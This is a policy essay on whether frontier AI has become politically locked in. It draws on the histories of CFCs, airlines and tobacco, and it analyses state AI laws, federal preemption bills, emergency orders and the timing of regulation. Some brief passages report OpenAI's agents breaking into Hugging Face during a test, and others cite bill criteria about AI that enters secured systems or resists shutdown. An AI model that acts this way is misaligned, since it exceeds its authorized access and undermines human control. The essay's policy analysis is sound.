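Most of the protected airlines and their unions opposed reform. But travelers could already see an alternative, because airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the board's control and charged roughly half as much on similar routes. Senator Edward Kennedy publicized the difference at hearings in 1975. United, the largest domestic airline, then broke with the others and backed deregulation, expecting to gain from the freedom to expand. Alfred Kahn, an economist who became the board's chairman in 1977, loosened its rules before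 Congress acted. The House passed the Airline Deregulation Act by 363 votes to 8, and it became law in October 1978. The board closed at the end of 1984.

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik asks why some reforms last after the attention that produced them fades. In the case of airline deregulation, Congress had abolished the agency through which airlines could have regained their protection. New airlines entered, old ones such as Braniff, Eastern and Pan Am collapsed, and the survivors invested in hub airports suited to open competition. Few of them had reason to want the old rules back. Patashnik contrasts this with the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which closed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates. The act left in place the lobbies and the congressional committees that wrote tax breaks, and many new ones appeared over the following years.

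A limit on frontier AI could erode in the same way if the same companies kept the same plans and waited for attention to fade. It would be more likely to last if they reorganized around it, for example by investing in products built on existing models. But the board also kept newcomers out for 40 years, which is a warning to supporters of licensing.

### Tobacco control

Proof of harm weakened the tobacco companies less than one might expect. In 1964, when about 42 percent of American adults smoked, the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. Congress required warning labels and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 1971. For the next 25 years, the companies blocked most stronger federal laws and almost never lost in court. In June 1998, a bill to raise cigarette prices and regulate nicotine got 57 votes in the Senate, three short of the 60 it needed,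 after the industry spent about $40 million on advertising against it.

By then the companies were losing elsewhere. Starting in 1994, states sued them for the cost of treating sick smokers, and leaked documents showed that executives had privately called nicotine addictive decades earlier. Liggett, the smallest of the major companies, settled in 1996 and later agreed to help the states against the others. In November 1998, five months after the Senate bill failed, the four largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to restrict their marketing.

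Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco in 2009, with the support of Philip Morris. Rivals complained that limits on advertising would protect Philip Morris's position as market leader. By 2022 smoking had fallen to about 12 percent of adults. Taxes, smoke-free workplaces and public knowledge of the risks also contributed to the decline, and it is hard to say how much each did.

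The 1998 settlement also gave the states a stake in the industry's survival, because the payments they receive depend on cigarette sales. When an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond in 2003, many state attorneys general supported reducing it, since a bankruptcy could have interrupted those payments. Governments that tax AI companies to pay for retraining or electricity could gain a similar interest in the companies' growth.

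### What frontier AI shares with these industries

| What weakened the incumbents | CFCs | Airlines | Tobacco | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Other chemicals, developed mostly after the treaty | Cheaper airlines already flying within big states | Minor | Existing models could meet many needs under a cap, but not the demand for more capable ones |
| A split industry | American producers backed a treaty before European ones | United backed reform | Liggett helped the states | Divided over audits, untested on a binding cap |
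| Proof of harm | Strong by 1988 | High fares, easy to compare | Strong by 1964; evidence of deception from 1994 | Documented accidents, but no agreement about catastrophic risks |
| A restructured market | Producers moved to substitutes | New airlines and hubs | Little | None yet |

Of these cases, frontier AI most resembles CFCs. A few companies make most of the product, and the leading American ones say they would accept restraint more readily if it also bound foreign rivals. But CFCs brought in 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and DuPont could sell its customers something else, while OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their revenue from frontier models. A cap on training would be closer to the CFC phaseout than a ban on deployment, because the companies could keep selling existing models.

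Proving harm is harder with AI. Scientists could measure ozone loss while it was still partial, but a future loss of control over AI may give no comparable early measurement. The tobacco litigation suggests that a company's internal records can matter as much as proof of the harm itself. Documents showing that an AI developer released a model it had privately judged too dangerous to release might do more to produce a limit than another accident would.

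### How people can overstate AI lock-in

Some claims that AI is locked in describe only its growth, and governments have limited growing industries before. American cigarette consumption had risen for most of the century before the Surgeon General's 1964 report, and CFC production was rising when governments agreed to halve it. The best reply is that growth still matters if each addition makes it harder to change course, as it did with railways. EH.net's *Path Dependence* notes that new lines nearly always copied the track width of the lines they connected to, even when engineers preferred another, and that owners of existing lines were reluctant to change unless their neighbors did too. Yet in 1886 railways across the American South moved the rails on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days to fit the northern width. The owners could coordinate, and nearly all of them gained. A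 cap on AI training would need similar coordination among companies that might not gain from it.

The choice of examples can also mislead. Suppose 100 industries face a serious proposal for a limit, and half of them are hard to limit. Governments succeed in limiting 10 of the hard ones and 40 of the easy ones. Someone who studies only the 50 that escaped will find that 80 percent were hard to limit, compared with 50 percent of all 100. Social Security and QWERTY raise the same problem because they are famous for having lasted. A defender of the theory can reply that researchers can still learn how a mechanism works from survivors, even if they can't learn how often it succeeds. Researchers can't estimate that rate from CFCs, airlines and tobacco either, because those industries are well known for having lost. A fair study would list every industry that faced such a proposal in a given period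 and follow them all.

AI may also persist because people find it useful, in which case Liebowitz and Margolis would see no mistake to correct. But something useful can also be locked in. Retirees, for example, defend Social Security because it is useful to them. When something better appears, customers who stayed only because a product was useful will switch quickly, as buyers of video recorders did when VHS offered longer recordings, while locked-in customers will stay even if they would prefer the alternative.

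Rivalry between states is the most serious competing explanation, and the historical cases offer little evidence on it because none of the three products offered one country a military advantage over another. Timing can help distinguish rivalry from lock-in. The United States and China were already rivals in technology in 2020, before AI companies had much money or many users. If rivalry is the obstacle, a cap would have been almost as hard to adopt then as it is now, and it should become much easier if China accepts inspections. If the industry's American defenders are the obstacle, the difficulty should have grown along with them, and they should keep resisting even if China stops.

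Proponents of lock-in can reply that lock-in and rivalry with China reinforce each other, because companies cite China when they oppose limits and a larger industry makes falling behind look worse. That is plausible, but it means that rivalry counts as evidence of lock-in only if the industry's growth intensified it.

### What would count against AI lock-in

If lawmakers limited AI after a catastrophe, that would not refute the claim that the industry had been locked in, because a large enough shock can break any lock-in. A testable claim has to specify in advance the limit, the group expected to defend the industry, and the period it covers.

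Researchers could record which House members support a bill in 2027 and again in 2029, keeping its text the same. The bill might, for example, require a federal license to train models above a set amount of computing power. Between those years, some districts will gain many AI jobs and much investment, while politically similar districts will gain little. An accident or a change in the national mood should affect both groups. If AI's growth creates local defenders, support for the bill should fall more, or rise less, in the districts that gained the most.

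Suppose support for the bill rises from 40 to 50 percent among members from districts with little new AI investment. If it rises only from 40 to 42 percent among members from districts with heavy investment, AI's growth probably kept support there about 8 points lower than it would have been. If support reaches 50 percent or more in the heavy-investment districts too, the claim that local jobs and investment are making this limit harder to pass will have failed.

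That result would not rule out lock-in through national donors or the whole economy's reliance on AI, because both would affect every district. Researchers could test for those by checking whether countries where AI use and investment grew fastest were slower to adopt the same limit or quicker to abandon it. The strongest evidence against lock-in would be a country with a large AI industry adopting a binding cap on training, without a major accident or a deal with its rivals, and still enforcing it several years later.

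## Adding to, reinterpreting and outgrowing existing rules

A binding cap on AI training would be an abrupt change, and most institutions change more slowly. Mahoney and Thelen (2012), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, use the British House of Lords to show that slow, piecemeal changes can matter as much as sudden ones. The Lords began to take shape in the thirteenth century, and by the early nineteenth century most of its members had inherited their seats. Britain became a democracy without abolishing it. Parliament ended the Lords' power to veto most laws in 1911, let governments appoint members for life from 1958 and removed most of the hereditary members in 1999.

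In their scheme, how a rule changes depends on whether its defenders can block change and how much room the rule leaves for interpretation.

| | The rule leaves little room for interpretation | The rule leaves much room for interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can block change | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders cannot block change | Replacement | Conversion |

Layering adds new rules to old ones. Reformers use it when they can't repeal a precise rule but can pass another alongside it. Drift occurs when circumstances change but a rule doesn't, because someone who gains from the mismatch blocks any update. Conversion puts an old rule to a new use, which is easiest when the wording is loose and nobody can stop officials from reinterpreting it. Replacement, which Mahoney and Thelen call displacement, substitutes a new rule for the old one.

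*Gradual institutional change* (Understanding Society, 2013) quotes James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen's view that slow change starts in the "soft spots" between a rule and its interpretation or enforcement. The political scientist Giovanni Capoccia cautions that people who benefit from existing rules can also channel, delay or prevent gradual change.

The scheme predicts layering and drift in the US Congress, where a minority of senators can block most bills. Agencies and courts can reinterpret a law without a vote, so conversion is more likely there. State legislatures have fewer veto points than Congress, especially where one party controls the whole government.

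### State laws as new layers

California passed the first American law written for frontier developers, SB 53, in September 2025. It covers companies that train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. They must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

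New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the general reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates a state office to oversee large developers. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Its main addition is probably outside audits, since California's law requires none and a federal bill targeting all three states' laws would override state audit requirements.

These laws make developers disclose more, but they don't cap the size of the models they may train. They are also hard to spread to states where the industry has allies. Utah's HB 286 used the same threshold as California's law and passed a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader to oppose the bill, which died in the Senate. The bill's sponsor and the majority leader were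 both Republicans.

### The fight over preemption

The technology industry's main response to state laws is preemption, in which a federal law or action overrides them. The first and broadest attempt came in 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz led an effort to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from a budget bill. A second attempt, in that year's defense bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

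Trump then acted without Congress. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes his December 2025 executive order, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. States with listed laws would lose access to some federal broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that a president can't cancel state laws. Even so, a state that expects a lawsuit or a loss of money may change its law.

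Colorado is a possible example. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". But Polis had voiced doubts about the original law when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it before Trump's order, so the lawsuits may only have hastened a retreat. Colorado also continued to regulate AI. Its attorney general proposed rules in August to carry out the act, as the law firm Proskauer noted.

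Preemption returned to Congress in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Trahan published an outline of a revised version on November 19, after Democrats had won the House.

| Proposal | What states would lose | What federal law would add | Status in early December 2026 |
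|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | No comparable rules | Removed by the Senate |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Audits every six months for the largest developers | Draft only |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules for developers on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Licensed auditors and emergency orders | Introduced in the House |
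| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only weaker rules on those subjects | The same, plus audits when AI helps build its successors | Outline only |

Over 17 months, the proposals took less power from the states and gave more to federal regulators. The sponsors had different aims, so the shift wasn't a series of concessions by one negotiator, but it does suggest that a bill with broad preemption and few federal safeguards can't pass. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two software trade groups supported the June draft, while unions, consumer groups and the leaders of a House Democratic AI commission rejected it.

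Supporters of preemption want to spare companies from following 50 different sets of state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites a trade association's estimate that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue due to faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the association's assumption that state laws slow adoption.

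The revised bill would make federal law a floor, so stricter state laws would survive. That would protect California's law from repeal by Congress but leave companies with the patchwork of state laws they wanted to avoid. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

The July version also has weaknesses. It bars states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets, but legislators had already passed all three, so courts would have to decide what "new" means. The clause would also override any state requirement that developers get approval before training a model, but it doesn't mention a flat ban on training above a certain size. A state could arguably pass such a ban but not require outsiders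 to verify compliance. A court might well disagree, and developers could train their models in another state anyway.

### Emergency orders

The most powerful part of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight, would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A suspension order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and people who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

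The secretary could not easily turn this power into a general pause. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order 90 days. To stop one developer's model for a year, the secretary would need a provisional order, a final order and three renewals. The final order and each renewal would require a new written finding of imminent risk, so stopping five developers for a year would take 20 findings. The secretary would also have to lift each order once the danger had passed.

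Even so, this is more than the state laws offer. LawAI, a legal research institute, opposed the June draft but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The July bill narrowed the preemption and strengthened the federal powers.

### New uses for old powers

Officials can sometimes restrain AI with laws that legislators wrote for something else. The Federal Trade Commission has been able to act against unfair or deceptive business practices since 1938. In 2021 it used that power to make Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition models developed with pictures from users the company had misled. Congress had never voted on whether the government may order a company to destroy an AI model.

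The same loosely worded power can also serve the other side, depending on who controls the FTC. In July 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

Courts have also applied product liability law to chatbots. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with a lawsuit against Character.AI, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used heavily before he killed himself. The company later stopped open-ended chats for minors and settled the case. Liability can make a company withdraw a harmful product, but a judge in such a case would have no reason to cap training across the industry. The bills in Congress that would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents are examples of layering instead, because they would create new rights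 to sue.

Export controls come closest to limiting frontier AI itself. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights (a model's learned numerical values) of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply. Its November 2026 rule on Chinese developers' use of overseas data centers was also an export control. Neither rule needed a vote in Congress, so officials could act quickly, but their successors can easily undo such rules.

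Similarly, a state that delays a data center's connection to the electricity grid can slow AI development without passing an AI law. But in October 2025 the energy secretary asked federal regulators to use their authority under a 1935 law to speed up large connections, including those for data centers. Grid officials can't easily tell whether a data center is training a new model or running an old one, so their powers suit a limit on construction better than a cap on training.

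The FRONTIER Act would close off some of these routes. It would make emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from improvised orders. It would also stop officials from using another law if the emergency power proved too narrow.

### A ban on superintelligence

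In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed replacing the current permission to build advanced AI with a prohibition. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would, according to Crowell & Moring, bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress sets up a federal agency to protect the public.

The ban's reach depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. Its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorization and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Anthropic already credits its models with a large share of its research work, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The ban would probably cover models that companies already sell if meeting one criterion were enough, but if a model had to meet all of them, developers could argue that none does.

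Other proposals are similar. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to ban models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorized systems. Representative Ted Lieu wants companies to maintain a way to shut down their systems.

Mahoney and Thelen's scheme suggests that an outright ban will fail as long as its opponents can block it. The Sanders bill would need the votes of 60 senators and the signature of a president who opposes such limits. The bill's pause might also be short, because it could end once the new agency existed. The agency would then regulate development, perhaps through licensing.

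### How a fixed threshold drifts

California, the failed Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act all use 10<sup>26</sup> operations to define a frontier model. The number stays the same while developers learn to get more from each operation. If efficiency triples every year, near the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take a third as many next year. The table compares this with the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

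| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability | Above 10<sup>26</sup>? | Above 10<sup>25</sup>? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | At the threshold | Yes |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No | Yes |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No | Barely |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No | No |

The leading developers won't escape this way, because they keep using more computing power. At the growth rate INET found, a company that trains a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would use about 1.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> in two years. The developers that escape will be followers that match today's leading models with less computing power. That matters little if the main danger comes from the newest models, but a great deal if today's models can already help someone build a weapon.

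Drift would do more damage to a cap, because even the leading developers could keep improving their models without exceeding it.

Lowering the threshold could correct for drift, but the FRONTIER Act only lets the responsible official raise it. The bill requires that official to consider efficiency gains, even though they are a reason to lower the threshold. Lowering it would require another act of Congress, which the same minority that can block a new law could block. The European Commission, by contrast, can amend the EU's threshold without a new act of the full legislature.

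The two-by-two table doesn't fit this case well. It associates drift with rules that leave much room for interpretation, but the threshold drifts because it is exact. An agency could interpret "dangerous model" to include a small but capable one, but it can't lower a threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> through interpretation.

### Europe's later deadlines

Companies can gain from gradual changes to a law even if it is never repealed. The EU's AI Act was supposed to impose duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions, from August 2026, and on AI in regulated products from August 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law gave companies 16 more months for the first group, until December 2027, and 12 more for the second, until August 2028.

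The Commission had argued that companies couldn't comply without technical standards, which were late. That was a real problem, but it also meant that slow work by standards bodies, in which companies take part, could delay a law. Although the amending law loosened some rules, it also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

The postponed duties apply mainly to particular uses of AI. The EU did not postpone its separate rules for general-purpose models, so the delay is only indirect evidence about limits on frontier AI. The delay does show that a distant start date gives a law's opponents time to change it before any regulator or auditor has begun work that depends on it.

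### Small rules that create their own defenders

Supporters of a limit can try to use gradual change deliberately. *Overcoming the Tragedy of Super Wicked Problems* (Levin, Cashore and colleagues, 2012) proposes this for climate policy. A sweeping law may not pass, and if it does, a later government may repeal it. The paper suggests starting with a modest rule and asking what would make it immediately hard to reverse, what would deepen support for it over time and what would bring in new supporters.

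Auditors and evaluators are the most obvious candidates to organize in defense of frontier AI rules. The FRONTIER Act would license independent organizations to assess the largest developers' safety practices. These organizations would be few and would have a lot to lose if Congress repealed the law, so they would meet Olson's condition for political action.

But the number of auditors might stay small. The requirement covers only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, which probably means fewer than ten American companies. Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so the rule itself gives them no way to bring in more clients and thus more auditors.

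Auditors may also defend parts of their business that make their audits less trustworthy. Public companies in the United States have had to hire independent auditors since the 1930s, which gave accountants a lasting interest in the requirement. In 2000, when regulators proposed to stop accounting firms from selling many consulting services to companies they audited, several large firms lobbied against the plan and got a weaker rule. That year Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Congress imposed stricter rules in 2002, after Enron had collapsed.

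AI auditors could oppose a cap for the same reason. A hypothetical auditor might earn $30 million a year, $24 million of it from assessing new models. A cap that stopped new frontier models would cost it most of its income. If the law also paid it $40 million a year to check data centers' compliance, it would come out $16 million ahead. Whether auditors support a stronger limit therefore depends on whether that limit would give them work.

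State officials are already defending their power to regulate AI. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act. IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* reports that the Republican governors of Florida and Arkansas had opposed an earlier revival of preemption. State officials dislike losing authority over any subject, so this isn't yet good evidence that AI laws create their own defenders. Researchers could check whether lawmakers from states with frontier AI laws were more likely to sign than similar lawmakers elsewhere.

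### Whether small steps lead to a cap

Audits and incident reports would give a government much of what it needs to enforce a cap. It would know which companies train frontier models, it would have people who can inspect them, and it would learn sooner when something goes wrong. Some of those reports might also persuade legislators that a cap is necessary.

A modest law could instead satisfy legislators who would otherwise have voted for more. Suppose 45 senators will support a cap in any case and another 15 will support it only if Congress has done nothing else about AI. Passing an audit law first would cut support for the cap from 60 votes to 45. To get back to 60, the audits would have to turn up evidence that won over at least 15 senators.

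The history of CFCs is encouraging for supporters of small steps, because fear of further national limits helped persuade American producers to back a treaty. State AI laws may have had a similar effect by giving companies a reason to accept federal rules in exchange for uniformity. OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in September 2026, but by then accidents and public anger were also adding to the pressure for them, so the state laws were at most part of the reason.

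Moving from federal rules to an international limit would be harder. American states can't make treaties. A president also couldn't use the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders to carry out a lasting agreement with China, because each order requires a finding that a particular developer's model presents an imminent danger. If both countries stopped training and the danger receded, the commerce secretary would have to lift the orders holding American developers back.

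## When a window for limiting frontier AI closes

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that governments could easily change a technology while it is new, but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". If he was right, supporters of small steps may be wrong to assume that they will have time to take larger ones.

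Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it was still easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the effects of leaded gasoline. Today the harms are obvious, but so many other technologies depend on the car that changing it means changing them too.

### Growth, harm and political power

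Collingridge gave a technical reason why the window closes. Callander adds a political one, that the growth which reveals AI's harms also makes the industry more powerful. He traces this power to the votes of people who work in its firms and supply chain (numbers), public sympathy (message), money, and votes in the places that decide elections (coverage).

By late 2026 the AI industry had gained a great deal of money but much less political strength from jobs, public sympathy or geographic reach. Data centers employ few people once they open, and two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll expected AI to do more harm than good. New data centers had given the industry a presence in many states, but voters there mostly restricted the centers when they had the chance. Callander concludes that the problem gets harder the longer policymakers delay. That follows only if the industry's money outweighs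 the sympathy it loses as it grows.

Older industries offer some support for the opposite view. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on 40 years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that supporters of controls often fail in their first one or two attempts but have the advantage over time. As an industry grows, its harm becomes harder to dismiss, and engineers find cheaper ways to reduce it. Americans were already driving millions of polluting cars when regulators began to limit car emissions.

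But catching up works only if the harm is gradual and reversible. The article also finds that risks are hardest to manage when they come from new causes or from broad, poorly defined capabilities, and AI use seems to fit that description well. Training frontier models is closer to nuclear power and aviation, where fairly few organizations, all technically skilled, run the dangerous systems and regulators can build in precautions.

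Callander considers it a pure loss when lobbying locks in early firms' methods, whereas lock-in through practice at least makes people better at using the methods they chose. Either kind of lock-in could make a limit on frontier AI harder to adopt. If AI's harms came from the dominant kind of model, governments would find it much easier to restrict that kind with an alternative ready to replace it.

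### Learning by waiting or by using

Economists disagree about whether to slow AI down until people understand it better, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that evidence of harm arrives at the same rate no matter how many industries use AI. Society then learns as much by waiting as by using AI, and waiting keeps industries from adopting something they can't later abandon. In their main example, there is a 20 percent chance that AI has disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half the industries using AI by then can't switch back. If nothing goes wrong, the estimated chance that AI has disastrous uses falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40.

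The best policy in this example takes about 40 years to bring AI into every industry. If AI improves faster, the best policy takes almost 60, because a more capable technology would do more damage in a disaster. These estimates depend on rough guesses about the risk and the damage, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the true values are very uncertain.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms only by using AI. Suppose AI brings benefits of 4 a year but has a 50 percent chance of also doing damage of 10 a year. (The numbers are invented, and the example lasts two years.) A government has several options:

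- If it never allows AI, it gets 0.
- If it allows AI everywhere at once, it expects to lose 1 in the first year. It then knows whether AI is harmful. If AI is safe, the country gains 4 in the second year, and if not, the government withdraws it. The expected total is 1.
- If it waits a year while laboratories find the answer, the expected total is 2, since it avoids the first year's loss.

Waiting is the best choice here only because the laboratories learn about the harms during the year. If they learned nothing, the year would be wasted. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* therefore argues that, except for people who are very worried about AI, the case for a pause depends on being able to learn about the harms during it.

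If the government allows AI everywhere and can't withdraw it afterward, the expected total falls from 1 to −2. Gans treats reversible and irreversible adoption separately, and finds that when adoption is irreversible, a government may do best to start with limited use. With a 42 percent chance of harm, for example, it should begin with a little under half of AI's possible uses.

Callander mainly adds that the industry's growth can make a reversible decision irreversible. In the example, allowing AI everywhere at once is better than never allowing it only if the government has at least a two-in-three chance of still being strong enough to withdraw it. With an even chance, the expected total is −0.5. A government that wants to learn by using AI therefore has reason to protect its power to withdraw it.

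These models are about using AI, so they fit a cap on training imperfectly. Under a cap, people would keep learning about the harms of existing AI systems but learn little about larger ones. Testing is also not always safer than use, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

### What acting too early costs

The mere threat of a rule can discourage useful work. Gans cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patents on medical implants fell by 35 percent after it became possible that product liability would be extended. Patents are only a rough measure of innovation, and the figure doesn't show how many patients went without a better implant.

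An early rule may also regulate the wrong thing. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during negotiations. If the EU had passed the original draft quickly, it would have needed a new law to address ChatGPT.

A limit that turns out to be unnecessary can also discredit the people who asked for it and make legislators less willing to listen next time.

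Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he also wanted to keep several technical options open and avoid relying on a few very large installations. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that people who can't predict a technology's harms can't know how much flexibility they need. He suggests developing a range of options and making sure at least some are easy to correct.

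Lawmakers could make an AI law easier to correct by giving it an expiry date or a threshold that officials can raise or lower, but this would also make the law easier to weaken. Supporters who are sure they have chosen the right limit will want to entrench it, while those who are unsure have more reason to accept a review in a few years.

### Callander's remedies

Callander suggests two ways to let the AI industry grow without letting it overpower the government. One is to give an independent agency authority over AI early on. The Senate's 60-vote rule makes an agency hard to create, but also hard to abolish. He asks how different finance might look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the abuses of the 2000s instead of after them. At a minimum, Congress could decide now which existing agency is in charge, so that companies can't choose the most lenient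 one.

This protection had limits. In 2025 the bureau still existed but could do much less, after the Trump administration told its staff to stop most of their work and Congress nearly halved the cap on its funding. Congress made that cut in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority.

Callander's other remedy is to keep the sources of political power in separate firms. A company that trains models and sells them only to other businesses may be rich, but it has few employees and no public following. The companies that build popular apps on those models may have the public's sympathy but less money. Governments can influence this split by choosing whether their rules apply to models or to apps.

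He hopes that a divided industry would also tell officials more, because rivals would lobby against one another. But in his model with Li, adding firms made their advice less useful, so officials would still need to check what they were told.

### When opposition outgrows support

The window for a given limit has closed if the limit's opponents would remain stronger than its supporters even after a shock, such as a serious accident. If supporters are weaker in ordinary times but a shock would give them the advantage, only the ordinary window has closed.

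Suppose an industry doubles in size every year and its opposition to a limit starts at 1. Support for the limit is 2 in ordinary times and 8 after a shock. The table compares two assumptions about how the industry's size becomes political power. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| Years from now | Size of the industry | Opposition, if power grows in step with size | Opposition, if power grows as the square root of size |
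|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | **2** | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | **2** |
| 3 | 8 | **8** | 2.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | **8** |

If power grows in proportion to size, the ordinary window closes after one year and the shock window after three. If power grows only as the square root of size, so that an industry four times as large is twice as powerful, the windows close after two and six years. The square root may fit AI better, since the industry has gained much more money than votes or sympathy, but nobody has measured the relationship.

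The difference matters a lot to policymakers who don't yet know the right limit. Suppose they need two years to work it out. In the faster case, the ordinary window has closed by then, and they have one year left in which a shock could help. In the slower case, they finish just as the ordinary window closes and have four years left. If the chance of a shock is 20 percent a year, the chance of at least one in the time left is 20 percent in the faster case and 59 percent in the slower one.

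Support for a limit can grow too, as it did for many environmental rules. If support grew by 50 percent a year while opposition doubled, the ordinary window would close after about 2.4 years and the shock window after about 7.2. If support grew as fast as opposition, neither window would close. The industry's growth is therefore poor evidence that a window has closed unless support is measured too.

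Fast growth also leaves little warning before a window closes. When power doubles every year, then one year before the shock window closes, opposition is still only half as strong as the support available after a shock. *Radical Optionality* gives examples of institutions misjudging such trends. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency predicted that solar power would level off or decline, but the industry kept growing by roughly 25 percent a year.

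### How a shock reopens a window

Capoccia and Kelemen's *The Study of Critical Junctures* describes a common view that institutions stay stable for long periods between brief phases when much larger changes are possible. Choices made during these phases, called critical junctures, can put a country on a path that lasts for decades. In the model, a shock creates such a phase by raising support from 2 to 8. A shock could also weaken the opposition, for instance by convincing some companies that they need a limit.

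Germany's nuclear policy changed in this way. In 2010 the government extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors, and the window for a phaseout seemed to be closing. In March 2011, days after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, the government ordered the oldest reactors to shut down. That summer parliament voted to close the rest by the end of 2022.

The size of a political shock may have little to do with the size of the harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts expected public radiation deaths from Fukushima at about zero and attributes roughly 50 deaths to the evacuation. Supporters of Germany's nuclear phaseout could reply that the accident showed how much worse things might have gone. Either way, Germany took only a few months to make a decision affecting decades of energy supply, and a government that limits AI after an accident could be just as rushed.

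Having a bill ready before an accident can help supporters of an AI limit pass it afterward. The American accounting reforms of 2002 had cleared a Senate committee a week before the telecommunications company WorldCom revealed a huge accounting fraud, and President George W. Bush signed them into law about five weeks after the revelation. Suppose that, on an arbitrary scale, support for an AI limit jumps to 8 after an accident and then halves every three months, while opposition stays at 3. Supporters will have the advantage for a little over four months, which may be enough time to pass a finished bill but not to write and pass a new one.

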